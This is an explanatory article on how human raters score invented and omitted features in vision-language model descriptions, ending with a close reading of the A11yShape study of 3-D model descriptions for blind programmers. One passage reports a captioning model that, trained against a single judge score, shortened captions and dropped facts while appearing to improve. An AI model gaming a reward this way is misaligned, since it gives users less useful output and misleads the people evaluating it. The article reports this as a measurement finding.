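# Human ratings of invented and omitted features in vision-language model descriptions

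## What it means for a description to invent or omit a feature

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images, usually with some text, and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, label large collections of pictures and write descriptions. Many of these descriptions are for readers who are blind or have low vision (BLV people) and cannot easily check them against the picture. Most VLMs have three parts, as Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. A visual encoder converts the image into tokens, a connecting module maps those tokens into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model writes the text. The language model can write a fluent sentence about a picture even when the picture doesn't support it.

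A description can invent a feature that is not there or omit one that is. Researchers often measure both failures by asking a small panel of people to score each description from 1 to 5. Readers need to know what a study counted as an invention or an omission to interpret its scores, because researchers define these differently.

A *feature* is anything about the pictured thing that a description can state or omit, such as a part, colour, count or position. A *false positive* is a feature that the description states but the thing does not have. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as a disagreement between the content of an image and the text about it, and they sort the disagreements into objects, attributes and relations. In their example, a model wrongly reports a laptop and a small dog (objects), a man's long hair (an attribute) and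 a bicycle in front of him (a relation). A *false negative* is a feature that is present and matters, but that the description leaves out. No description mentions everything, so somebody has to decide which omitted features matter.

### A worked example

A 3-D model of a toolbox might have ten features that matter: a box-shaped body, the body's grey color, a flat lid, a handle on the lid, the handle's blue color, two latches at the front, hinges at the back, a tray inside, rubber feet, and a slot for a label. A VLM writes a description that makes eight claims. Six are correct, and the other two, that the handle is red and that a padlock hangs from the front, are wrong.

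| | The toolbox has it | The toolbox does not have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The description states it | 6 true positives: body shape, body colour, lid, handle, latches, hinges | 2 false positives: red handle colour, padlock |
| The description does not state it | 4 false negatives: blue handle colour, tray, feet, label slot | no limit |

Two ratios summarise the table. *Precision* is the share of the description's claims that are correct: 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of important features that the description states correctly: 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60.

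The fourth cell explains why nobody reports the remaining ratios that could be built from such a table. A true negative would be a feature that the toolbox lacks and the description does not mention, such as a propeller or a second lid, and there is no limit to how many of these one could list. Padilla, Netto and da Silva make the same point in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* about programs that draw boxes around the things in a photograph. Any image contains infinitely many boxes that the program should not draw, so the field relies on precision and recall. If we put a number in the cell anyway, the share of correct decisions depends on how many absent features we list. With a list of 100, two of which the description wrongly claims, 104 out of 110 decisions are correct, or 95%. With a list of 1,000, the same description scores over 99%.

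True negatives can be counted when a tester fixes the list of features in advance. In the POPE benchmark, which Liu and colleagues cover in their survey, a model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a person in the image?" The absent objects are chosen either at random, because they are common in the dataset, or because they tend to appear alongside things in the picture. But POPE tests answers to questions, and a free description comes with no such list.

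Even the two usable ratios depend on how the grader counts. If a grader splits "two latches at the front" into a part, a count and a position, the same description makes ten claims, eight of them correct, and its precision rises to 0.80. True details missing from the list cause more trouble. Suppose the description also mentions a scratch that really is on the lid. A grader who looks at the object finds seven correct claims out of nine, for a precision of 0.78, with recall still at 0.60. A grader who only compares the description with the list of ten counts the scratch as invented and gets a precision of 0.67.

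A model sometimes mentions a detail that is real but missing from the reference. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a paper on detailed captions for video and sound, gives this as a reason why its own test cannot reliably detect content unrelated to the input. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a captioning model to make fewer errors of both kinds, addresses the problem by checking the image. Its test set has 160 images with captions written by people. A model judge (a language model or VLM that scores in place of a person) lists every difference between the new caption and the human one, then checks each contradiction and extra claim against the image. An extra claim is not penalized if the image supports it, and one that the image cannot settle does not count as a hallucination either.

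### One wrong colour, one error or two

The padlock appears once in the table, but the red handle appears twice because the description includes a red handle that does not exist (a false positive) and omits the blue one that does (a false negative).

*SPICE* (2016), an automatic measure for image captions, counts a wrong attribute twice. It breaks a caption and a reference into units for objects, attributes and relations, and calculates precision and recall from the units that match. If a handle is red in the caption but blue in the reference, "handle, red" matches nothing in the reference, which lowers precision, and "handle, blue" matches nothing in the caption, which lowers recall. If the caption left out the colour, only recall would fall.

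In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) instead told human raters to count an error against precision, then mentally correct it before scoring recall. Under that rule, the toolbox description keeps its precision of 0.75, but the handle now counts as blue when recall is scored, so there are three omissions instead of four and recall rises to 0.70. The padlock can't be corrected this way because nothing on the toolbox corresponds to it. *ClaimDiff-RL* has a similar effect because its judge assigns each difference a single type, so a false contradiction counts as a hallucination and only a fact absent from the caption counts as an omission.

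Both conventions have merit. A blind reader who hears "red" acquires a false belief and also lacks the true one, so counting the error twice reflects a real loss. But it also makes one mistake look like two and penalizes a near miss more than saying nothing. To interpret a study's results, readers most need to know which rule the raters used. Raters who are given no rule have to make one up, so two careful people can give different completeness scores to the same description of a handle wrongly called red.

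### Why one number is not enough

A VLM can raise its precision by saying less. The description "This is an object" has perfect precision but almost no recall. *ClaimDiff-RL* shows this happening during training. In one arm of the experiment, a judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with instructions to weigh both correctness and coverage, and training pushed the captioning model towards higher scores. Judged by the score alone, the model appeared to improve. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more facts.

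The opposite mistake is to treat a measure of recall as a measure of hallucination. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against doing this with an existing test in which a judge gets one target, such as "stain" or "arch", and decides whether the caption mentions it. A "no" means that the model omitted the target and is not evidence that it invented anything. Wordy models mention more targets, so anyone who took these scores for a measure of hallucination would conclude that wordier models invent less.

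Averaging precision and recall into one figure does not help much either. The usual combination is F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 for the toolbox. A description with precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.75 has the same F1, but its reader learns about more of the features that are present and is misled more often.

### What a panel's scores mean

Counting requires someone to list the features and check every claim. For a *Likert rating*, the rater instead looks at the object, reads the description and picks a point on a short ordered scale for one quality, typically from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). *A11yShape* (2025), a study of a 3-D modelling tool for BLV programmers, used such scales and linked one, "completeness", to false negatives and another, "avoidance of hallucinations", to false positives.

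On that second scale, a higher score means fewer inventions, and a 5 means the rater noticed none worth marking down. The score is a judgment rather than a count, so a 4 might mean one trivial invention in a long description or two that the rater thought forgivable.

Suppose five people rate the toolbox description for avoidance of hallucinations and give it 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. The *panel mean* is 4.0. The *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, is about 1.2. If all five had given a 4, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. The spread matters here because the person who gave a 2 may be the only one who noticed the padlock.

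*Inter-rater agreement* is how closely different raters' scores for the same description match, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. It is not the inverse of the standard deviation, because scores can also vary between descriptions. If two raters both give one description a 5 and another a 3, they agree perfectly, but the four scores have a standard deviation of about 1. Raters can also agree completely without being accurate, as when five raters all overlook the padlock and give a 5. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes this distinction for people and programs that sort papers into fields, where reliability shows whether the classifiers agree with each other but not whether they match the truth.

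### Objects with more than one side

A 3-D object has a back and an underside, so no single picture shows all of it. A VLM normally receives the object as a set of flat pictures from different angles, and the same part can look like different things in different pictures or be visible in only one. A common solution has been to caption each view separately and then use a language model to merge the captions. But that model receives only text, so when two captions conflict, it cannot check the object to find out which is right.

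Kabra, Matthey and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects*, examined a pipeline of this kind called Cap3D, built from 2023 models, in which GPT-4 merged captions of eight views. For one jar, some captions mentioned banana chips or yellow chips and another mentioned yellow peas. GPT-4 had been told that all the captions described one object, but its merged caption put both chips and peas in the jar. To find such cases without human labels, Kabra and colleagues divided the number of words in the merged caption by the number in the longest single-view caption. For Cap3D this ratio went as high as 5.6, meaning that the merged caption contained the words of at least five captions. Very high ratios reliably indicated hallucination, but the ratio missed errors in plenty of short merged captions, such as "a banana and a chicken".

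Newer models still have this problem. In *More Views, More Problems?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026) used a camera on a robot arm to photograph real tools and 3D-printed replicas from many angles. They then had GPT-4.1 merge the captions from each view, with instructions to resolve conflicts and keep the most precise details. Merging sometimes helped with real tools, as when "red and yellow pliers" became "insulated combination pliers". The printed objects lack the usual textures and materials, so their individual captions were much noisier, and merging them often gave a worse result than using a single picture from above. A printed wing nut, which has flat wings for turning it by hand, was described as a "Black three-blade boat propeller". Only the color is right, but the rest is specific and coherent, so a reader who cannot see the object has no reason to doubt it.

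VLMs can also invent features when no merging is involved. In an earlier study that used one overhead picture per object, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) found that a VLM mistook a black printed wing nut for an oval chocolate with a light brown filling. Giving one model all the pictures together avoids the merging step, but the model can then mix up what the pictures show. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) documents models that answer a question about one object or viewpoint with details from another.

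The remedy that Kabra and colleagues propose reduces inventions but can cause omissions. Instead of merging captions, it keeps the single-view caption that the VLM itself rates as most likely when its scores are added up across views. This prevents the description from putting both chips and peas in the same jar, but, as they acknowledge, it also tends to drop details that appear in only a few views. Human raters can also misjudge such details if they don't check every view. Someone who never looks at the picture of the underside will take the toolbox's rubber feet for an invention if the description mentions them, and will not notice the omission if it doesn't.

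## Rating correctness and completeness separately: the case from image captioning

Image captioning researchers have been collecting human ratings for well over a decade. Many ask people to rate each caption's accuracy separately from how much of the picture it covers. *A11yShape* does much the same for descriptions of 3-D models.

### What a single score hides

Some early rating scales did not penalize omissions. *SPICE* reports that for Flickr8K, a set of about 8,000 photographs, three experts scored each caption from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (describes it without any errors). On that scale, "a dog" qualifies for a 4 as a caption for a photograph of a dog dragging a child out of a river, because it leaves out the child and the rescue but contains no errors.

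Like F1, a score that combines both kinds of error can give the same total to captions with different mistakes. THumB, Kasai and colleagues' rating protocol, gives every caption one score from 1 to 5 for precision and another for recall. One photograph in their study shows an otter on the sand next to two frisbees. "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" got 3 for precision and 4 for recall, while "A small animal laying on a rock with three frisbees" got 4 and 3. Both average 3.5, though the first calls the otter a dog and the second only describes it vaguely.

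Any total also has to weight the two errors against each other. THumB's total weights precision and recall equally. *RubiCap* (2026), a paper on training captioning models, includes a prompt that has a model judge score accuracy, completeness, clarity and hallucination from 0 to 10. The total is the average of the first three minus 1.5 times the hallucination score, so one extra point of hallucination lowers the total as much as losing 4.5 points of completeness. Either weighting might suit some users. Kasai and colleagues note that recall could matter more on social media, where captions have to engage people, and they publish the separate scores so that others can choose their own weights.

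Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) went further in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* and chose not to collect an overall score from 1 to 5. They argue that defining what each point means for overall quality is "difficult and could introduce bias". Their experts rated correctness, completeness and three qualities of the writing separately, then made an overall judgment by picking the best of three texts.

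### Weighing errors without a list

The other two arguments are that a person can do things a tally can't. One is that a rater can judge how bad an error is. *SPICE*, the automatic measure that matches units of meaning, gives no partial credit when one element of a unit is wrong. Kasai and colleagues object that it can therefore penalize calling an otter a dog as much as calling it a car. In THumB, raters give a 4 for precision when a caption has a fairly minor problem, such as calling a red suitcase pink, or makes a claim that the picture neither contradicts nor confirms.

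Raters also don't need a prepared list of features. To judge recall, THumB's raters found it useful to ask, "what image does the caption lead us to imagine?" If the caption fits many pictures quite unlike the real one, recall is low. The raters don't lower the score when a caption omits details a reader would assume anyway, such as a double-decker bus being red.

This helps most with unusual pictures, because their important details are hard to predict. One photograph shows a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. Two machine captions mentioned the red hydrant and the water but not the rainbow, and got 5 for precision and 3 for recall. A human-written caption that mentioned the rainbow got 5 for both. CIDEr, an automatic measure that compares a caption's wording with that of captions people wrote earlier, gave the human caption the lowest score of the three.

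With this freedom, the ratings depend entirely on the rater's judgment. Kasai and colleagues complain that earlier ratings "depend highly on individual annotators' discretion". They wrote a detailed rubric to narrow that discretion, but the rater must still decide whether a toolbox's label slot matters.

### The 2015 MS COCO challenge

MS COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. In its 2015 captioning competition, people judged 15 systems, plus human captions and random ones. Two of the five measures were ratings from 1 to 5, one for correctness (incorrect to correct) and one for amount of detail (lacking details to very detailed). The raters were crowdworkers, all native speakers living in the United States. They gave three answers per question and 255,000 judgments in total, according to *SPICE*, which works out to 1,000 images per entry for each question.

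*Show and Tell* (2016), which describes Google's entry, gives the results for the top five systems:

| Entry | Correctness | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSR Captivator | 4.15 | 2.57 |
| MSR | 4.14 | 2.66 |
| Google | 4.11 | 2.74 |
| Montreal/Toronto | 3.93 | 2.83 |
| Berkeley LRCN | 3.92 | 2.79 |
| Human captions | 4.84 | 3.43 |

Among the five systems, the order for detail is almost exactly the reverse of the order for correctness. The gaps are small, about a quarter of a point from top to bottom on each scale, so the difference between any two systems is weak evidence. But separate scales should be able to detect this kind of trade-off, which an average would have hidden. The human captions scored highest on both scales, so a caption can be more detailed without being less accurate.

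The ratings did not determine the winners. Google and MSR shared first place based on two other measures, the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's and the share that they mistook for human-written. *Show and Tell* calls the remaining measures "merely experimental", and *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) says they were meant to find out which aspects make a caption good.

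Separate ratings were useful for checking automatic measures. *SPICE* reports that across the 15 systems and the human captions, BLEU-4, which scores a caption by the runs of words it shares with reference captions, had a correlation of 0.58 with correctness and −0.63 with detail. A team that picked its best model by BLEU-4 therefore risked choosing one whose captions lacked detail, and could have detected this only with a separate rating for detail.

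Ratings of detail do not measure recall, though. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (Hu, Misra and van der Maaten, 2019) reused the challenge's instructions word for word, and the people who rated detail did not see the image. Without the image, a rater can judge how rich the text is, but not whether the details are real or whether important ones are missing. An invented detail, such as the toolbox's padlock, would probably raise the description's score.

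The same experiment shows the risk of comparing averages from different studies. In Hu and colleagues' ratings, captions by UpDown averaged 3.27 for correctness and 2.20 for detail. UpDown is newer than any system in the 2015 challenge, yet the top five systems there all scored above 3.9 for correctness. In THumB, captions by a version of UpDown averaged 4.29 for precision and 3.50 for recall. The raters, images and instructions were not all the same, and such differences are enough to move an average by a whole point.

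### THumB and the missing rainbow

THumB replaced the question of how detailed a text is with how much of the important content in a picture it covers. Four of the authors did the rating themselves. They took 500 MS COCO photographs, each with four machine-written captions and one by a crowdworker, and shuffled the captions to hide their sources. They wrote the rubric while scoring the first 250 captions, then applied it to the rest.

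Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. Kappa corrects for chance and is 1 when two raters agree perfectly. But one author scored each caption, a second checked those scores and changed them where necessary, and both had helped write the rubric. Independent raters would probably agree less. Other people can still use the protocol. In *GPTs Are Multilingual Annotators for Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024), three student volunteers applied it to captions for 100 images after the scoring was explained to them.

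Human captions averaged 4.82 for precision and 4.35 for recall. The best model, VinVL-large, averaged 4.54 and 3.97, trailing by 0.28 on precision and 0.38 on recall. The weakest, UpDown, trailed by 0.53 and 0.85. All four models were further behind on recall than on precision. They tended to describe a scene generically and leave out what was unusual about it. For one picture, all four wrote that a man was holding a tennis racket on a court, while the human caption described a player showing "controlled excitement while a crowd watches".

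At the time, human captions ranked 250th on the public MS COCO leaderboard, which ordered entries by CIDEr, and some researchers had claimed superhuman performance. THumB's ratings suggest that this claim arose because automatic measures were barely sensitive to omissions. An overall human score would also have ranked human captions above machine captions, but it would not have shown that coverage accounted for the larger part of the difference.

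### Longer captions and newer models

Both studies evaluated systems that are now outdated. THumB's captions averaged about ten words, while a current VLM can easily write a hundred or more, which gives raters far more claims to check.

*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada et al., 2025) introduces LongCap-Arena, a benchmark of long captions. Its relevance scale covers wrong objects, attributes and relations, and its descriptiveness scale measures how thoroughly the caption covers the image. To help raters judge descriptiveness, the researchers showed them automatically generated outlines of the objects in each image, as a cue to how much detail to expect. These outlines work somewhat like the feature lists that ratings were supposed to replace, and their use suggests that coverage of a busy image is hard to judge unaided.

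Rating captions is hard even for attentive people. Six further participants rated the test captions, and Matsuda and colleagues compared each person's ordering with the benchmark's scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged roughly 0.5 for both correctness and completeness. A single rater's scores for a long caption are therefore a fairly rough guide to the scores a larger group would give it.

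In *ITIScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using more raters. In their benchmark, ICBench, 15 trained raters scored each of 40,800 captions, half short and half long. Ten models wrote the captions, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, which both now have newer versions. ChatGPT-5's long captions scored well on relevance but lower than Gemini 3's on completeness, a difference that a single score could easily have hidden.

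The table shows that the protocols changed in other ways too. All use five-point scales, and the MMHE row covers only the captioning part of the benchmark by Oi and colleagues.

| Protocol | Scale for accuracy | Scale for coverage | Captions | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS COCO challenge, 2015 | correctness | amount of detail | 17 sets, for 1,000 images | crowdworkers, three answers per question |
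| THumB, 2021 | precision | recall | 2,500, for 500 images | four authors, at least two per caption |
| MMHE, 2024 | correctness | completeness | 300, for 100 images | five experts, three per caption |
| LongCap-Arena, 2025 | relevance | descriptiveness | over 100 words on average, for 7,805 images | 1,020 annotators |
| ICBench, 2026 | relevance | completeness (long captions only) | 40,800, for 2,040 images | 30 professionals, 15 per caption |

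The names of these criteria are not fully interchangeable. ICBench defines relevance as both describing the main content of the image and avoiding unrelated information, so a caption that omits the main object loses points for relevance even if it invents nothing. Xu and colleagues also convert each person's ratings to distances from that person's own average before combining them. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters, but the resulting score is relative and can't be read as "4 out of 5".

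### When the scales rise and fall together

If two scales measure different things, some captions should score well on one and badly on the other. *AGIC* (Sai Teja, Urlana and Mishra, 2025) is an awkward case. It presents a captioning method that amplifies the parts of an image a model attends to most, then has the model caption the altered image. Evaluators rated 50 of the method's captions from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and relevancy, and the averages were 4.04, 3.64 and 4.26 respectively. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), was between 0.75 and 0.88.

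Completeness and relevancy had a correlation of 0.81, relevancy and correctness 0.79, and correctness and completeness 0.72. Sai Teja and colleagues take this as a sign that people assessed the captions consistently, but it could equally mean that people gave each caption much the same score on all three scales. Squaring the correlations shows that completeness and relevancy share about two thirds of their variation, and correctness and completeness about half.

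The true overlap may be larger, since noise in ratings usually lowers a correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Using the agreement figures for either of AGIC's two datasets as reliabilities, the corrected correlation between completeness and relevancy is about 1, which would mean the two scales measure the same quality. The corrected correlation between correctness and completeness is about 0.9. These figures are rough because the correction assumes that a rater's errors on the two scales are unrelated. Raters who give a caption higher scores on every scale because they like it violate that assumption, and in that case the raw correlations are already too high.

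Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Evaluators were to judge correctness by whether a caption accurately identified "all prominent objects", so a caption that leaves out a prominent object can lose points for correctness as well as completeness. In one of the paper's examples, AGIC's caption for a picture of two men and a dog playing with a ball in the sea doesn't mention the dog. Leaving out the dog is purely an omission, but it can lower both scores under these definitions.

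In *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs* (2015), crowdworkers rated "relevance", meaning how much the description conveys the image content, and "thoroughness", meaning how much of the image content the description conveys. The definitions are worded so similarly that the difference is easy to miss. Across three datasets, each caption source's average scores on the two scales differed by at most 0.37, and both scales always ranked the sources in the same order. THumB uses explicit rules to keep its scales further apart. It corrects errors before scoring recall and assigns every wrong count to precision, so describing two frisbees as "three frisbees" is a precision error, while "some frisbees" is a recall error.

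Even with perfect definitions, correctness and completeness ratings should correlate somewhat, because a cluttered, badly lit photograph gives a model more chances both to invent things and to miss them. Models can also differ in which scale they do better on even when the two ratings correlate strongly across captions. Suppose model A gets 5 for correctness and 4 for completeness on an easy picture, then 3 and 2 on a hard one, while model B gets 4 and 5, then 2 and 3. Both ratings fall by two points for each model, but A is more accurate and B is more complete. The MS COCO and ICBench results show this kind of difference between systems, and they are the best evidence that the two scales can measure separate things.

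AGIC's ratings could not reveal such a difference because the evaluators rated only AGIC's captions. But AGIC also reports a manual count of errors, which is more informative than the three average ratings. The count found 7 hallucinations and 12 omissions in the sample from Flickr8k, and 11 hallucinations and 14 omissions in the sample from Flickr30k, a larger collection of the same type. Omissions were more common in both samples, which fits the lower average for completeness. The count also suggests that AGIC invented more on Flickr30k, which the published averages can't show because they combine the two datasets. Correctness and completeness ratings for the unmodified model are still needed to show whether amplifying parts of the image increases both coverage and inventions.

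## The A11yShape study: fifteen raters and eight 3-D models

Most studies that rate accuracy and coverage separately use photographs. *A11yShape*, presented at an accessibility conference in October 2025, applies the method to printable 3-D models built on a computer. The descriptions are meant for blind and low-vision programmers who want to build such models. In one study, 15 sighted students rated descriptions on five scales. In a separate study, four blind or low-vision programmers relied on descriptions while building models and ran into problems that the ratings barely reflect.

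### From code to description

In most 3-D modelling software, people drag and rotate shapes on a screen, which rules out anyone who depends on a screen reader (software that reads text aloud). OpenSCAD is a free alternative in which people create shapes by writing code. For example, the line "cylinder(h=20, d=5)" makes a cylinder 20 units high and 5 across. A blind programmer can write that line but can't see the shape it makes.

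A11yShape provides the missing feedback. It renders the 3-D model from the top, bottom, front, rear, left and right, then sends the six pictures and the code to GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI. GPT-4o describes the model, answers questions about it and changes the code on request. *New AI tool opens 3D modeling to blind and low-vision programmers* (2025), a news article from the University of Michigan School of Information, gives an example in which GPT-4o describes a tall, thin cylinder in the middle, joined at the bottom to a cube.

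GPT-4o receives all six pictures together, so no second model has to merge separate captions. In Cap3D, that merging step led to a description of one jar as containing both chips and peas. The code should also help, because it often names the parts and specifies how many there are. In the code for one participant's helicopter, the landing gear has its own labelled block, and a loop that runs three times makes the three blades of the main rotor. GPT-4o would have to recognise the landing gear and count the blades if it had only the pictures.

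Code and pictures can also conflict, for example when one part is hidden inside another. A prompt in the paper's appendix supplies both but includes an instruction for GPT-4o to rely on "the images of the model rather than the code". It also requires a one-sentence summary followed by details and forbids describing each angle separately.

### Five scales for 3-D models

The researchers wanted to check that the descriptions were accurate enough for sighted people. They developed their own scales in internal discussions because they said there was "no existing usable metric" for AI-generated descriptions of 3-D models. Captioning researchers had already been rating correctness and completeness for a decade, but their scales were meant for single photographs and didn't specifically cover how parts fit together, which matters a great deal to someone building an object. New scales were a reasonable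 choice, though their scores can't be compared with earlier results, and *A11yShape* reports no trial of the wording before the raters used it.

Each scale runs from 1 to 5:

- **Geometric accuracy:** how accurately the description captures the shapes, proportions and details of individual components.
- **Spatial relationships:** how well it conveys where the components are and how they connect.
- **Clarity and comprehensibility:** how well written, organised and understandable it is.
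- **Completeness:** whether it includes all the significant features visible across the six views.
- **Avoidance of hallucinations:** whether it keeps to what is present in the 3-D model, without fabricating elements.

Completeness, according to the paper, "is related to 'false negatives' of AI recognizing model components". The entry for hallucinations has the same wording with "false positives". "Components" is narrower than it may look. It clearly covers parts, but it's less clear that it covers colours, counts or positions. The toolbox from the worked example shows where different mistakes would probably end up:

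| Mistake in a description of the toolbox | Scale whose wording fits it |
| --- | --- |
| A padlock that does not exist | Avoidance of hallucinations |
| Hinges at the front instead of the back | Spatial relationships |
| A round body instead of a box-shaped one | Geometric accuracy |
| Four latches instead of two | Geometric accuracy or avoidance of hallucinations |
| No mention of the rubber feet | Completeness |
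| No mention of the tray inside | None, if the lid is closed in all six pictures |

The padlock, the misplaced hinges, the round body and the extra latches are all false positives, but only the padlock clearly belongs on the hallucination scale. A strict rater might take points off that scale for all four, since its definition also requires the description to keep to what is present, and the paper gives no rule for such cases. Readers therefore have to check three scales to find out how often the descriptions were wrong, and two of those scales also penalize omissions. For example, a description can lose points for spatial relationships by putting the hinges in the wrong place or by not saying where they are.

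The tray raises a different problem. The completeness scale covers only visible features, so a description can omit the tray without lowering its score. But if GPT-4o learned about the tray from the code and mentioned it, a rater who found no tray in the six pictures of the outside would have good reason to call it a hallucination. The description would then score lower on avoiding hallucinations because of a true statement. This may never have happened with the eight descriptions in the study, but the definitions allow it.

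Raters also had to decide for themselves which features were "significant". Kasai and colleagues' THumB protocol narrowed that kind of judgment with a rubric and worked examples, whereas each A11yShape scale has only a sentence or two of explanation.

### The ratings

The 15 raters came from a physical computing course that taught 3-D modelling and printing. Seven studied user experience design, three industrial design, three computer science and two art. All had made 3-D models, for purposes such as animation, product design and printing. They were better suited to the job than the crowdworkers who rated many photo captions, because people who have designed objects are used to working out a shape from flat views of its sides.

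The raters scored eight descriptions, each shown with six pictures of the 3-D model it described. If all fifteen raters scored every description on every scale, there were 120 scores per scale and 600 in all.

| Scale | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance of hallucinations | 4.52 | 0.74 |
| Clarity and comprehensibility | 4.28 | 0.86 |
| Spatial relationships | 4.25 | 0.84 |
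| Geometric accuracy | 4.12 | 0.86 |
| Completeness | 4.11 | 0.91 |

All five means are above 4, which *A11yShape* calls "overall excellent performance", and the paper concludes that the descriptions are reliable. It singles out the hallucination score as a strength that suggests "high reliability in representing only features actually present". It describes completeness and geometric accuracy as "slightly lower but still strong" and names both as areas for improvement.

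The means suggest that GPT-4o omits more than it invents, but they don't establish it, because a similar gap appears in ratings of human writing. Completeness is 0.41 below avoidance of hallucinations here, and in THumB, captions written by people scored 0.47 lower for recall than for precision. The two studies used different scales and material, so the match could be a coincidence. But raters may find it easier to give full marks for saying nothing false than for leaving nothing out, whoever wrote the text. Without a human description of the same eight 3-D models, there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to GPT-4o.

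### What the design can support

The ratings do rule out frequent, obvious errors in GPT-4o's descriptions. The fifteen raters knew the subject and could see the pictures, and most of their scores were "good" or "excellent". If GPT-4o had regularly invented prominent features, such as wings on a robot, some raters would surely have noticed, and a score of 4.52 would be hard to explain.

The researchers go further and conclude that the findings validate prompting with several views and the code. The study can't support that conclusion because every description was produced this way. To test whether the code helps, they would have needed the same raters to also score descriptions of the same 3-D models written from the pictures alone. A drop in the hallucination score from 4.5 to, say, 3.5 would have suggested that the code helps, while an unchanged score would have meant that it added nothing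 raters could detect. Removing some of the six views would have tested whether using several views helps.

The study also didn't test how well the raters notice errors. One way to do this is to plant errors before scoring, for example by adding a padlock to some descriptions and deleting a real part from others. If nearly all the raters marked down the padlock, a 5 for avoiding hallucinations would be good evidence that a description contains no obvious inventions, but it would be much weaker evidence if half of them missed it. Without planted errors, the mean of 4.52 could be high because the VLM seldom invents things or because the raters seldom notice when it does.

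Then there is agreement. *A11yShape* gives no agreement statistic in its account of the validation, and its appendix contains only prompts. The standard deviations can't stand in for one. Consider two ways of arriving at roughly the published figures for completeness:

- All 15 raters give three descriptions a 5, four descriptions a 4 and one description a 2. The mean is 4.13 and the standard deviation is 0.93.
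- Every description gets the same mixture of scores: six 5s, six 4s, two 3s and a 2. The mean is again 4.13 and the standard deviation is 0.88.

The paper charts the spread of scores on each scale, which is more than many studies do, but two different situations would produce similar charts. In one, all the raters single out the same description, so they agree perfectly and the researchers should find out what GPT-4o left out of it. In the other, every description gets the same mixture of scores, so the raters disagree about all of them and no description is worse than the rest. A mean score for each of the eight descriptions would have shown which was the case.

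The paper also doesn't identify the eight 3-D models, and their complexity affects how many features a description could omit. A cylinder on a cube has far fewer than the bacteriophage that participants explored in the user study, a virus with a many-sided head and spindly leg-like fibres. The researchers acknowledge that their system works best with 3-D models made from simple, recognisable shapes. If most of the eight were like that, the scores are weak evidence about harder cases. Average ratings also don't show how many errors a description contains, and with fifteen raters, each average has a margin of error.

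Finally, the scores cover only one VLM, the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Several generations of newer models have since replaced it, so 4.52 and 4.11 record how one panel rated that version and don't indicate how often a current VLM invents or omits features. The method is still useful, as is knowing its gaps, which would affect the ratings of a newer VLM just as much.

### Four people who could not check the pictures

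The second study tested the whole system with four of its intended users, men aged 21 to 32 who programmed and used screen readers. One had no light perception, one could tell day from night, and two had low vision. None had used 3-D modelling tools before. Each attended three two-and-a-half-hour sessions over 11 days. After a tutorial, each modelled a skewer of candied hawthorn berries, a robot (in one case with a trailer) and a project of his own, for a total of 12 models. The experimenters helped with OpenSCAD syntax when asked but gave no hints about using the system.

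The participants gave A11yShape an average of 80.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and one of them called it "revolutionary". The score covers the whole system, including the code editor and version history, so it isn't a rating of the descriptions alone. The participants said more about the descriptions in the interviews.

Several participants doubted the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers, especially its counts. One participant, P4, received different counts of objects for the same 3-D model, which undermined his trust. This kind of error can be detected without seeing the 3-D model, because at most one of the counts can be right. However, P4's complaint doesn't establish whether GPT-4o invented objects by overcounting or omitted them by undercounting, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. The validation would have struggled to find this problem.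 Its raters judged only one description of each 3-D model, so they couldn't have seen GPT-4o change its answer, and none of their five scales was about counts.

The descriptions of the helicopter helped its builder, P2, who has low vision, but they also fell short. He first asked GPT-4o to make the entire helicopter, including an elliptical body, from one long prompt. When he selected the body, the description called it "a long cylindrical body", so he learned that GPT-4o had built the wrong shape. If the description had repeated his request and called the body elliptical, he would have had a much harder time finding the mistake.

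He started again and built the helicopter piece by piece. At one point the description mentioned two landing gears, but he could make out only one. The description was "different from what I can barely see", he said. He read the code and found that both existed but were not properly attached to the body. The description gave the correct count, but he needed his remaining sight and the code to learn that the parts were in the wrong place, and someone with no sight would have had only the code.

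In the finished helicopter, the main rotor isn't properly connected to the body, the tail rotor floats away from the tail, and the landing gear cuts into the fuselage. The researchers write that such problems often go undetected until late in the process, "if at all", so the descriptions evidently did not make them clear. A description can name every part of the helicopter without mentioning that two of them are floating. Gene Kim, a blind co-author of A11yShape, has since pursued this point in *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), which argues that high accuracy ratings from sighted evaluators can hide omissions that matter for editing.

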